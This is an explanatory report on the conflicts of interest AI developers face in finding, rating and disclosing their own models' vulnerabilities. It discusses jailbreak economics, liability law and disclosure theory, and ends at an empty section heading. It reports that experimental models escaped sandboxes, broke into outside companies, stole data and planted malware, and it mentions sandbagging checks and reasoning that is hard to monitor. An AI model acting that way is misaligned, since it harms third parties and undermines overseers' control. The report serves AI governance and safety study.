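# Conflicts of interest when AI developers find and report vulnerabilities in their own models

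## What counts as a vulnerability in an AI model, and who decides what is done about it?

A vulnerability in an AI model is a weakness, in the model or in the safeguards around it, that lets the model cause harm or help someone else cause it. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, search for these weaknesses before and after release. They usually also judge how serious each one is and decide what to do about it and how much to tell the public. Because these companies earn money from the same models, and a bad finding can delay a launch or lead to a lawsuit, the people who assess a finding work for an employer that would prefer it to be minor.

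### Three kinds of failure

Some failures have little to do with AI. A chatbot depends on login pages, databases and other ordinary software, and a bug there might let one customer open another's account and read their conversations. Security teams have dealt with such flaws for decades.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check the model's inputs and outputs. A model should refuse to tell a user how to build a bomb, for example, but a user with a jailbreak can get an answer by adding certain text to the question. The user doesn't break into a server or steal data, and any harm falls on people outside the system.

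A universal jailbreak works on many different harmful requests, but testers define the term differently. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), requires the same added text to work on many requests, perhaps in unrelated domains. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests safeguards, requires the attack to succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain.

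In a misalignment incident, a model acts against its developer's instructions or intentions without anyone tricking it into doing so. For example, an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, might delete backups to free up disk space after its developer told it to leave them alone. More serious cases have happened. FAR.AI mentions a developer that disclosed how an experimental model had broken out of its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties on severe risks, places the worst outcomes of this kind under "loss of control". The framework's use of the term includes autonomous conduct that would count as extortion or theft if a human did it.

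Whether a company will accept a report depends partly on the kind of failure it describes. At a workshop covered in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, a firm that runs bug-reporting programs, distinguished AI security, which protects AI systems from the outside world, from AI safety, which protects the outside world from AI systems. Most reporting channels developed around security. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability programs they have, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026). Both men report jailbreaks themselves and want better channels, so they have a stake in the issue, but a wider survey also found gaps in reporting. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*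 (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% offered no reporting channel and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

### Why a model failure is harder to pin down than a bug

A programmer can usually remove an ordinary bug by correcting a piece of code. An AI model has no such piece of code to correct, because its behavior is learned from data. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that data shapes these systems in place of a programmer's logic. Training gives a model an approximate boundary between the requests it will answer and the ones it will refuse, so some requests fall on the wrong side.

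Testers therefore tend to report a rate or a cost, whereas a software engineer might report that a bug exists. In July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four leading models and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for each. For Grok 4.5, the testers found one that worked in every domain tested, at a cost of $58. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that one would likely cost more than $14,000 for either model. Within a week, however, Barton-Cooper and FAR.AI's head, Gleave, were citing a universal jailbreak that had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. As FAR.AI acknowledges, finding no jailbreak shows only that the attacks tried did not produce one.

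Developers also cannot expect to remove the problem for good. CSET found that patches for machine-learning systems often fix a vulnerability only partly, and are expensive or considerably reduce performance. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, states that the institute's testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tried. A month later, 1,700 hours of attacks on Anthropic's defenses produced no universal jailbreak, but by April 2026 the institute had found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of work. Developers of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, cannot patch the copies people have already downloaded.

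This lets a developer truthfully answer almost any report by saying that every model has jailbreaks. But the institute also compared two models released six months apart, and its experts needed 10 minutes to break one and more than seven hours to break the other. It attributed differences in strength mostly to the effort and resources that companies put into their defenses. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. How easy a model is to jailbreak is therefore much better evidence of its developer's choices than whether a jailbreak exists.

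The same failure can also occur in models from several companies. The CERT Coordination Center, a clearinghouse at Carnegie Mellon University that passes vulnerability reports to software makers, described two such jailbreaks in a notice titled *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). One worked on products from eight companies and the other on products from seven, with almost identical wording each time. The center wrote that various vendors had altered their services in response, but of the seven companies it lists as contacted, only DeepSeek has a statement in its entry. DeepSeek called the matter a traditional jailbreak and not an "architectural-level vulnerability". Its entry reads "Not Affected" for the first jailbreak, although the notice names DeepSeek among the vendors affected by it.

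A researcher who finds something like this may not know whom to tell. At the 2024 workshop, Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, raised this question about flawed models that other firms have built products on. *Mind the Gap* (2024), a position paper on AI security reporting, lists vulnerability ownership among the problems it leaves unresolved.

### Six decisions between a flaw and the public

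Suppose a tester finds a prompt three weeks before launch that gets the new model to answer most of the biology questions it should refuse. Six decisions come before the public can learn of this weakness, and the developer usually makes all of them.

One decision came before the discovery, when somebody chose to look for vulnerabilities. Safety staff choose which dangers to test for, within a budget and a launch date that executives set. At OpenAI, the head of preparedness is responsible for much of this planning. SiliconANGLE (2025) lists the role's duties as developing threat models (accounts of how a model could do harm), running capability evaluations, setting risk thresholds and determining when a model needs more safeguards. The search continues after release. OpenAI says it may learn of an incident through automated monitoring, its employees, users, regulators or the press.

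A tester who finds a problem could write up the prompts, the success rate and the worst answers, or only mention it to a colleague. Safety staff and engineers mostly decide how much to record, but lawyers have reason to care, because a written record of a known danger may help someone who later sues. OpenAI says it may hold a retrospective after an incident "if needed", so a full written account of the lessons is not automatic.

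The company also has to rate how severe the finding is, and it uses that rating to decide how fast to act and whom to tell. Safety or security staff normally make that judgment under internal rules. OpenAI's incident plan has one procedure for determining whether an event counts as a safety incident and another for determining its severity. Outsiders have had no common scale for checking these ratings. Anthropic said so in July 2026, when it proposed a draft scale for jailbreaks related to hacking. Weeks earlier, a dispute over the severity of one jailbreak had led to its Claude Fable 5 model being taken offline.

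Safety staff and engineers can design a fix, but how much inconvenience customers should bear is partly a business question. A classifier strict enough to stop the biology prompt will probably also turn away some students and doctors, and product managers will hear their complaints. Anthropic accepted a similar tradeoff with Fable 5 when it gave the model's hacking classifiers a wider "safety margin" than before, knowing that they would block more harmless requests.

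If the fix will not be ready in time, someone has to decide whether to delay the release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The group may also ask for more testing, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's rules bar it from deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but its own people decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, which the company calls a "holistic judgment". Developers do sometimes hold a model back. FAR.AI reports that one leading lab delayed a launch until stronger safeguards against biological and hacking risks were ready.

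The last step is publication. Developers usually release a new model with a system card, a report that describes the tests they ran and the results. Evaluators told NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, that no standard governs what these reports include, and they can give little detail about how a company reached its results. Some developers also write risk reports, which argue how much catastrophic risk their models pose. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for such risks, requires these reports and lets the company redact sensitive details. When an incident occurs, OpenAI checks whether the law requires it to report and whether any other outreach is "advisable". Lawyers handle the legal question, while in most large companies executives and communications staff have a say in any other outreach.

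A reader of the system card sees only the findings that got through all six decisions. If nobody had tested the biology questions, or if the tester's finding had been rated low and dropped, the reader would not learn of the weakness, even if every line of the card were accurate.

### A conflict of interest does not require bad faith

The definition of a conflict of interest that fits best comes from medicine, where many doctors and researchers have financial ties to drug makers. In the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a committee of the Institute of Medicine defined it in 2009 as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's professional judgment about a primary one. For a doctor, the primary interest might be the patient's welfare, and the secondary interest money or professional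 advancement. The committee regarded most secondary interests as legitimate, but they become a problem when they outweigh the primary interest in a decision.

For someone who judges vulnerabilities at an AI company, the primary interest is to describe accurately what the model can do to people and to protect them. The secondary interests include revenue, the launch date and the company's reputation. OpenAI advertised its head of preparedness job in December 2025 at $550,000 a year plus equity. Whoever holds the job sets risk thresholds for products whose success raises the value of that equity, so the conflict comes with the job, however scrupulous the person is. The committee stressed that a conflict exists even if it sways nobody, and that people can be influenced without noticing.

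People accused of a conflict of interest often reply that critics should look at their motives or the quality of their decisions. The committee answered that outsiders can rarely establish motives, especially inside an institution, and that many people affected by a decision cannot judge its quality. Those who can judge it may be able to do so only after the damage is done. Both answers also apply to AI companies, perhaps more strongly, because outsiders often lack the test results behind a release decision.

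Anthropic used to commit to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its rivals did. In 2026, it separated what it would do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. That may well be right, but Anthropic would also lose business by pausing, and readers cannot tell from the argument alone how much that influenced its decision.

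Some secrecy has causes other than a conflict of interest. The committee distinguished conflicts of interest from conflicts of obligation, in which two legitimate duties collide, as when a doctor's duty of confidentiality to a contagious patient conflicts with the duty to protect others. A developer that withholds the text of a working jailbreak faces a similar conflict, because the public has a claim to know about the danger but publishing the text would help attackers. Staying silent also protects the company's reputation, so the same decision can serve both a legitimate duty and the company's own interest.

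### Who else tests, and on what terms

In first-party testing, a developer's own staff test its model. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, objected at the 2024 workshop that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves." A contracted evaluator is a separate organization that works under an agreement with the developer and often sees the model before release. An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic announced the first such arrangement, with the consulting firm Accenture, in September 2026. Independent testers have no agreement with the developer and typically use the product as any customer would. One organization can have more than one of these roles. FAR.AI, for example, tests unreleased models for developers and also publishes its own rankings. An auditor has the narrower task of checking a developer's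 claims and practices against a set standard and giving a formal opinion.

Governments also have their own testers. Britain set up the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2023, and by the end of 2025 it had studied more than 30 advanced systems. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST. Both test some models before release, by arrangement with the developers.

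Someone who comes across a jailbreak may be able to report it through a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounties for jailbreaks that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids them to reveal what they learn. Researchers who test a model outside such programs may be breaking the company's terms of use. A company can remove that worry by offering a safe harbor, a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith.

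Software security settled on a different practice, called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a vulnerability tells the maker first and keeps it secret for a limited time, often a few months, while the maker prepares a fix. After that, the researcher may publish. The CERT Coordination Center has helped arrange such disclosures since 1988. This practice gives the maker time to protect its customers without letting it keep the finding secret indefinitely.

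## Why might a developer look less hard, rate lower or say less than it should?

A developer pays to find and fix vulnerabilities, but much of the harm they cause falls on other people. If a jailbroken model helps a criminal write a computer worm, the owners of the infected machines will probably lose far more than the developer does. Economists call such costs to outsiders externalities, and companies tend to spend too little on preventing them.

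Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw, which will do $500 million of harm if the model is released with it. A test that would find the flaw costs $1 million, and a fix costs $30 million. Without the test, society loses $50 million on average. With it, society pays $1 million for the test and has a 10% chance of paying $30 million for the fix, which is $4 million on average. Testing and fixing is therefore worth $46 million on average.

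Now suppose the developer bears only 2% of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers. An unfixed flaw would cost it $10 million, so it would not spend $30 million on a fix. Since the test would not change that decision, the developer saves $1 million by skipping it. A developer that bears 10% of the harm would lose $50 million from an unfixed flaw. It would pay for the fix and come out $20 million ahead, but this would happen only one time in ten. The test is therefore worth $2 million to it on average, or $1 million after subtracting the test's cost.

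| Developer's share of the harm | Its loss from an unfixed flaw | Would it fix a known flaw? | What testing is worth to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $10m | No | –$1m |
| 7% | $35m | Yes | –$0.5m |
| 10% | $50m | Yes | $1m |
| 100% | $500m | Yes | $46m |

The developer that bears 7% of the harm would fix the flaw if somebody reported it, but it will not pay to look for it. In this example, the same is true of any share between 6% and 8%. A company can therefore respond responsibly to every flaw it learns about and still search too little. More generally, a developer gains from testing only if p × (sH – F) is greater than T, where p is the chance of a flaw, s is the developer's share of the harm H, F is the cost of a fix and T is the cost of the test.

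Real developers don't know these numbers, but there is good reason to think their share of the harm is often small. In the United States, people injured by a company's carelessness can sue under tort law, which covers wrongful injuries, but they have to show what caused the injury. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that someone whose bank login is stolen with a model's help may never learn that AI was involved.

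A company also can't pay out more than it has. The Yale law professor Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could do $200 billion of damage. Raising its safety spending from $10 million to $50 million could cut the chance of this disaster from 1% to 0.5%. That would save society $1 billion on average. But the developer can lose at most $5 billion, so it would save only $25 million on average, less than the extra $40 million it would spend. The leading developers are worth much more than $5 billion, but a large enough disaster would put them in the same position.

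Ramakrishnan thinks this problem is less severe under a negligence rule, which makes a company pay only if it failed to take reasonable care. A jury might decide from the extra $40 million that the company had been careful, and then the company would owe nothing.

### Delay, rivals and shareholders

Much of the cost of a fix may come from delaying the model's release. While engineers strengthen a safeguard, the company earns nothing from the new model and may lose customers to a rival. If competition raised the cost of the fix in the example from $30 million to $60 million, even the developer that bears 10% of the harm would release the model with the flaw. Society would still gain $440 million from fixing a known flaw.

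Several lawsuits accuse OpenAI of giving in to this kind of pressure. The best known concerns Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, allegedly after encouragement from ChatGPT. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, moved GPT-4o's launch to May 13, 2024, to beat Google's Gemini by one day. It also alleges that the company squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week, and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. OpenAI replied that the model had passed thorough testing, including for effects on users' mental health. These are the claims of opposing parties, but they show where a court might look for evidence of haste.

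Competition can also lead to low severity ratings without anyone being dishonest. Van der Merwe and his coauthors compare the problem to the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. The companies most eager to release models will tend to be those that judge their models safest, whether or not they are right. If five equally careful teams assess similar models and make honest errors in both directions, the team that most underestimates the risk will probably launch first, and its rivals will then have a reason to hurry.

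Severity ratings are likely to come under pressure because a high rating can lead to a costly fix, a delay and awkward conversations with customers or officials. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that developers like to advertise their models' resistance to attacks by outside testers, and accepting that a universal jailbreak exists damages that claim. Ratings also involve judgment, so a manager who wants a lower one can usually find a respectable argument for it, such as that the attack takes unusual skill or that the same information is already in a library.

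Investors add to the pressure when a company needs their money. OpenAI and Anthropic are spending enormous sums while cheaper models threaten their sales. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, says in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that both are vulnerable to such competition, particularly as they seek public investors through stock offerings. A serious finding just before an offering could lower a company's share price. Hiding it is risky too, because American investors can sue a company whose offering documents leave out important facts.

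Ramakrishnan describes a worse possibility. A company that has learned of an enormous harm but has not yet lost the resulting lawsuit may "gamble for resurrection". It expects to go bankrupt anyway, so it has little to lose from further risks that might earn enough to save it.

Employees who own stock also share these incentives. Someone who holds $2 million of a company's stock loses $20,000 if a delay lowers the company's value by 1%, but may lose nothing if a stranger is harmed. Stock can also encourage caution, since a disaster that bankrupted the company would make it worthless. Ramakrishnan notes that directors and executives would lose status and power as well as money. But such a disaster is unlikely and its date is unknown, while a delay causes a certain loss this quarter.

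### The danger of writing it down

In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues warned that fear of lawsuits could discourage AI companies from investigating or documenting the risks of their models, because the record might help a plaintiff prove negligence. The plaintiff usually has to show that the harm was foreseeable and that the company did not take reasonable care, and an internal report that describes the harm in advance helps show both. If the report shows that the company knew of the danger and went ahead anyway, a jury may also award punitive damages, which are meant to punish the company rather than compensate the victim.

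*Operational Agency* (2026), an article on responsibility for AI systems, says it is well established that courts can accept a company's safety reports and risk analyses as evidence of what it knew. It also argues that the existence of AI safety logs creates a duty to act on them.

Lawyers in other industries have warned companies about putting dangers in writing. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cites such advice from the legal website FindLaw, which gives the example of an engineer who emails his supervisor about a possible defect. The paper also cites *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company*, the lawsuit over the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, as a precedent for companies losing in court because of their internal communications about risk.

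The invented example shows why this could reduce testing. Suppose the developer that bears 2% of the harm would bear 10% if there were a record that it had known about the flaw. If it found the flaw, it would fix it, because the fix costs $30 million and leaving the flaw would cost it $50 million. But testing would then cost $4 million on average, including the occasional fix, while not testing would cost only $1 million in expected lawsuits and lost customers. The extra penalty for knowing makes the company fix the flaws it finds, but not testing is $3 million cheaper on average.

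Barton-Cooper and Gleave extend the argument to reports from outsiders. Acknowledging a jailbreak report creates evidence that the company knew about the jailbreak, so the company has a reason not to reply. An overworked safety team could also leave reports unanswered, and outsiders could not easily tell which was the cause.

Keeping careful records can also help a developer legally. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that more transparency and better documentation can make AI development both safer and cheaper. American courts judge negligence by asking what reasonable practice would have been, so voluntary safety standards already have some legal force. A developer that can show it followed them has a defense. OpenAI used its records this way in the Raine case, citing its published safety scorecard as proof that GPT-4o had passed its tests. Ramakrishnan adds that a company's top lawyer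 can use negligence law to argue for more testing, since good practice offers some protection against ruinous damages.

Which effect is stronger probably depends on the finding. Records of tests passed, or of flaws found and fixed, help the company's defense. A record of a serious flaw that the company did not fix could hurt it, and is also the record the public would most want to see. The warning rests mainly on the incentives and on long experience with toxic chemicals and other dangerous products, so it is not evidence that any AI developer has avoided keeping records.

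Van der Merwe and his coauthors suggested that legislatures could require companies to investigate and document risks, make doing so count as evidence of care, or replace negligence with strict liability for some risks. Under strict liability, a company would pay for the harm however careful it had been. By 2026, Ramakrishnan, one of the coauthors, doubted that this would solve the problem, because evidence of bad conduct would still bring punitive damages and evidence that a model had caused the harm would become even more costly to the company. A developer might then prefer to release an open-weight model, even though this makes misuse more likely, because it would have no logs tying its model to an attack.

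He also considers making a developer pay extra damages if it injured someone and failed to discover and disclose the incident, so that ignorance would cost it more. But he thinks no change to liability will be enough by itself, and that the law must require developers to investigate their risks before anyone gets hurt.

### The fight over Illinois SB 3444

In 2026, Illinois lawmakers considered removing much of the liability. Under the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly. The bill defined these as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm had to come about through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through a model acting on its own in a way that would be a crime for a human. In return, the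 developer had to publish and follow a safety protocol and publish a summary of its test results, with redactions for security and trade secrets.

OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes Anthropic's head of state relations calling the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability." Law professor Anat Lior also criticized it, saying that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities are typically liable whatever their state of mind, and that intent would be very hard to prove in a case involving AI. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked with legislators on bills to increase developers' liability, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible."

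In May, OpenAI changed its position. Its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that the company did not support the liability shield, according to a Transformer report reproduced in Miller's *It's just a bill* (2026). She said OpenAI had backed the bill as a step toward harmonized safety rules, and that some people had taken its silence on the shield for an endorsement. Her explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill's text, which requires developers to publish the safety protocol and the report only as conditions for receiving the shield. On May 22, the Senate sent the bill back to the committee that assigns bills, which is the last action listed in its official history (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026).

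OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed a stricter bill, SB 315, which the governor signed on July 6. It requires leading developers to undergo annual independent audits (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026).

Barton-Cooper and Gleave treat OpenAI's original support for SB 3444 as evidence that liability worries developers. It is reasonable evidence of that, but much weaker evidence that the worry affects what employees write down. The bill might have encouraged some record-keeping, because a company with less to fear from lawsuits has less reason to worry about what its documents reveal. But it would also have cut the developer's share of the largest harms to almost nothing, and in the invented example a share that small makes a company stop testing.

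The bill would also have left developers with reasons not to look closely for flaws. A developer that knew of a flaw and released the model anyway would be easier to call reckless than one that had never looked. The bill waived the publication requirements if a developer did not reasonably foresee a material difference in risk between a new model and one it had already evaluated. A developer that had not examined the new model closely might find it easier to say it foresaw no such difference.

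### When silence gives a company away

In theory, a developer should gain little from hiding bad findings. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that, under certain conditions, buyers should treat a seller's silence as bad news. The result is often called the unraveling theorem because one seller after another then has a reason to disclose.

Imagine four developers whose safeguards fail in 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% of attacks. If none of them publishes its rate, buyers will assume each has the average rate, 9%. The developers with rates of 1% and 5% therefore gain by publishing. Buyers then know that the two silent developers average 15%, so the one with a rate of 10% publishes too. Buyers can now work out that the last developer's rate is 20%, so it gains nothing by staying silent.

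The theorem holds only if buyers know that every company has the information, companies can prove what they say at little cost, and buyers draw the right conclusion from silence. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 what happens when buyers cannot tell whether a company has the information. Suppose there are eight developers. Four have measured their failure rates, which are again 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%, and four have similar models but never ran the test. The three with the lowest measured rates will publish. The developer with the 20% rate will stay silent, as will the four that did not test, whose models fail in 9% of attacks on average. Buyers cannot tell these five apart, so they assume each has the group's average rate of about 11%. The developer with the 20% rate therefore looks safer than it would if it published.

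When an AI developer's system card does not mention a test, readers often cannot tell whether the developer skipped it, ran it and found nothing, or ran it and disliked the result. If the developer published a list of every test it had run, even without the results, it would be much harder to hide a bad result by not mentioning the test.

People may also be too trusting. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) set up a laboratory game in which senders chose whether to reveal private information to receivers. The senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. They decided how much to withhold based on how they expected receivers to react, and on average their expectations were correct. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about what had been withheld, unless they got repeated feedback. A laboratory game is very different from a company choosing an AI model,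 and large customers can hire experts. But customers seldom find out what a system card left out, so they get little of the feedback that would teach them to be skeptical.

A law that requires companies to disclose product risks can discourage them from testing for those risks. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models companies that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. If disclosure is voluntary, a company publishes good results and withholds bad ones. A disclosure requirement prevents this, and the value to the company of learning its risk becomes E(π(h)) – π(E(h)), where h is the expected harm from the product and π is the company's profit. This is the average profit when buyers know the true risk, minus the profit when they assume an average risk. The value is positive, but lower than it would be if the company could withhold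 bad results, so fewer companies test.

The same thing can happen in the invented example, where testing was worth $1 million to the developer that bears 10% of the harm. Suppose the law made the developer announce every flaw it found, and each announcement cost it $15 million in sales, even after a fix. If it had to make an announcement one time in ten, the average cost would be $1.5 million, and testing would lose the company $500,000.

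Polinsky and Shavell found that buyers are better off when companies have to share whatever they know, but that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better overall, depending on how much testing a disclosure law discourages. The same holds under negligence. Under strict liability the two systems are equivalent, because customers are compensated for any harm and so don't need to know the risk. By contrast, Shavell's earlier *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994) found that sellers who were free to stay silent gathered too much information, and that making them disclose was desirable.

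The 2010 model assumes that the people harmed by a product are its customers. Disclosure puts pressure on the company because customers who fear for themselves buy less of a dangerous product. But if an AI model helps someone attack a hospital, the victims are not the people paying for the model. News of the flaw may then cost the company little in sales, and strict liability to customers would not cover the damage.

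Polinsky and Shavell note that requiring disclosure would clearly be desirable if the government could control how much companies test. But it is hard to know which tests to require. American rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test for fire resistance but not toxic smoke. A duty to report AI failures will have the same weakness unless someone also decides what developers must look for.

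### Reasons to look hard and speak up

Developers also have selfish reasons to find flaws in their models. Businesses that put a model in charge of their files and software want to know how it can fail, and may leave a supplier that hid something from them. A company that discloses a flaw itself can choose the timing and announce the fix at the same time, which is usually better for it than having a journalist or a plaintiff's lawyer discover the flaw. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that the reputational damage from a lawsuit deters companies more than the money they might have to pay. Fear of that damage can make a company more careful or more secretive, depending on how likely it thinks discovery is.

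Some of the people involved also believe what they say about the dangers. Ramakrishnan thinks it would be equally unwise to treat AI companies as driven entirely by narrow self-interest or as much more altruistic than other makers of dangerous products. Even von Thun, a critic, describes many of the industry's views on safety as "very genuinely held." Staff who care about safety can object to a rushed launch, as some at OpenAI allegedly did in 2024, or leave.

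Companies have published damaging findings. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic then reviewed its records and found that its own models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, after a contractor mistakenly connected a test environment to the internet. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, report that the models stole data in one case and planted malware in another, and that nobody detected the break-ins at the time.

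Freedman, who heads an organization that promotes independent verification, and Hadfield credit both companies for telling the public, and argue that no independent institution would have uncovered the incidents otherwise. Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence of candor than OpenAI's, because Hugging Face's security team had noticed suspicious activity before OpenAI spoke. But Anthropic searched its records only after a rival had made a similar admission, when the news would stand out less and a later discovery would have looked worse.

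### Do developers exaggerate the danger?

Some critics suspect the opposite, that developers overstate the dangers of AI. A warning that a model can break into well-defended computers also advertises the model's abilities. Warnings may also lead to regulation, which established companies can afford more easily than newcomers. When OpenAI publicized its support for California's AI safety law, SB 53, in August 2026, it said it wanted to raise standards across the industry. An expert told Fortune (2026) that the company's stance could also hinder competitors and reassure regulators and investors after the Hugging Face attack.

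The competitors most often mentioned are Chinese developers of open-weight models. A Mozilla report from September put open-weight models only about four months behind the leading closed American ones. Axios reported in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning American policymakers about powerful Chinese open models. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, finds the timing of calls to slow AI development "very suspicious," but told Tom's Hardware that the calls reflect both real safety concerns and commercial anxiety. Von Thun fears that the companies could form a "safety cartel."

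A developer could exaggerate some risks and understate others, because it gains if people think that AI in general is powerful and dangerous, that its own safeguards hold, and that its rivals' safeguards don't. A company's warnings about the technology are therefore no evidence that it is candid about its own failures. Admissions about its own product are more informative. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported that the share of misaligned outcomes on one internal test had fallen from 18.8% for the previous model to 3.4%, which is good for sales. It also reported that the new model's written reasoning was harder to monitor. This second finding is hard to explain as advertising, though a critic could reply that outside testers might have found it anyway.

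The policies a company supports also provide some evidence. SB 315 applies only to the largest developers, so it does little to keep out a small startup, and it subjects OpenAI and Anthropic to audits. That counts against the simplest version of the charge, but it doesn't rule out a subtler one, in which a company accepts a rule it can easily meet to prevent a stricter one.

Outside pressure may also affect how open a company is. Barton-Cooper and Gleave observe that Anthropic's most open channel for reporting jailbreaks covers hacking, the area where the American government had just intervened over Claude Fable 5, while its program for biological and chemical weapons remains much more restrictive. They infer that outside pressure explains the difference better than the severity of the risk. A company moved mainly by conviction should be more open about greater dangers, including those nobody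 outside is asking about.

The most direct evidence would come from comparing what companies write privately with what they publish. Internal severity ratings that were regularly higher than the public ones would suggest understatement, while lower ones would suggest exaggeration. Lawsuits or auditors with access could bring the internal documents to light. A cheaper option would be a blind test in which staff from several developers rated the same set of jailbreaks without knowing whose model each one had broken. Researchers could then compare those scores with the ratings each company had given its own jailbreaks. A consistent gap would reveal a bias whether or not anyone was aware of it.

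## What do developers' own safety reports reveal, and what do outside reviewers find missing?

METR, a California nonprofit that tests AI models, has come closest to comparing what a developer knows privately with what it publishes. Since October 2025 it has reviewed a series of reports in which Anthropic argues that its models pose little catastrophic risk, each time seeing material that the public could not. METR runs on donations and takes no pay from developers, though they give it free access to models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It has agreed with Anthropic's overall rating in every review, but has often found the report's evidence too weak to establish that rating.

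### How a safety report gets written

A system card covers one model. Staff start testing early versions during training, then test the finished model and write up the results. For example, Anthropic used a random sample of 1,000 test transcripts, some from partly trained versions, to check whether Claude Opus 4.6 was deliberately failing tests of dangerous abilities. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has written many commentaries on system cards, describes this check and others in *Claude Opus 4.6*.

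In a risk report, a developer describes how its model could contribute to a catastrophe and argues that this is unlikely, citing test results, records of the model's past behavior and descriptions of safeguards. Anthropic's policy calls for a report every three to six months, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The August 2026 edition has 186 pages.

Whoever writes either kind of document has a lot of discretion, beginning with the choice of tests. Anthropic has told other developers that calling a model safer than the last one only means that it "scored better on a set of evals someone built." Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports the company's warning that results can shift when testers rearrange the answer options or switch from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. A developer that measures safety by counting refusals will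 give a high score to a model that refuses every conversation about suicide, though Anthropic considers such a refusal a failure when the user is in crisis.

Testers also decide how much effort to put into drawing out a model's abilities, a process called elicitation. Suppose a model answers a certain kind of yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time. If testers ask each question 101 times and take the majority answer, and the errors are independent, the result will be right about 98% of the time, and the developer could truthfully publish either number.

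Anthropic described Claude Opus 4 as often making clear errors on tasks that required more than tens of minutes of independent work. METR thought the model might reliably complete many hour-long software tasks with a very expensive setup, such as one that took a vote over 1,000 attempts. It did not think this made Opus 4 dangerous, partly because the setup would be impractical. Anthropic sometimes admits that it did too little to draw out a model's abilities. It called one of its tests of whether Opus 4.6 could time harmful actions strategically "under-elicited", so it had less confidence in the result.

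A test score leads to action only if it crosses a threshold, and the developer sets the threshold too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A company may have good reasons to change a vague or badly placed threshold, but changes make it harder to compare ratings from different dates. The ratings are also hard to interpret, because two readers can attach very different probabilities to a rating of "very low".

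Finally, the company decides what to remove before publication. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping some safety information private: it could help malicious actors, or it is commercially sensitive, like details of computing power and training.

### A wrong answer about training

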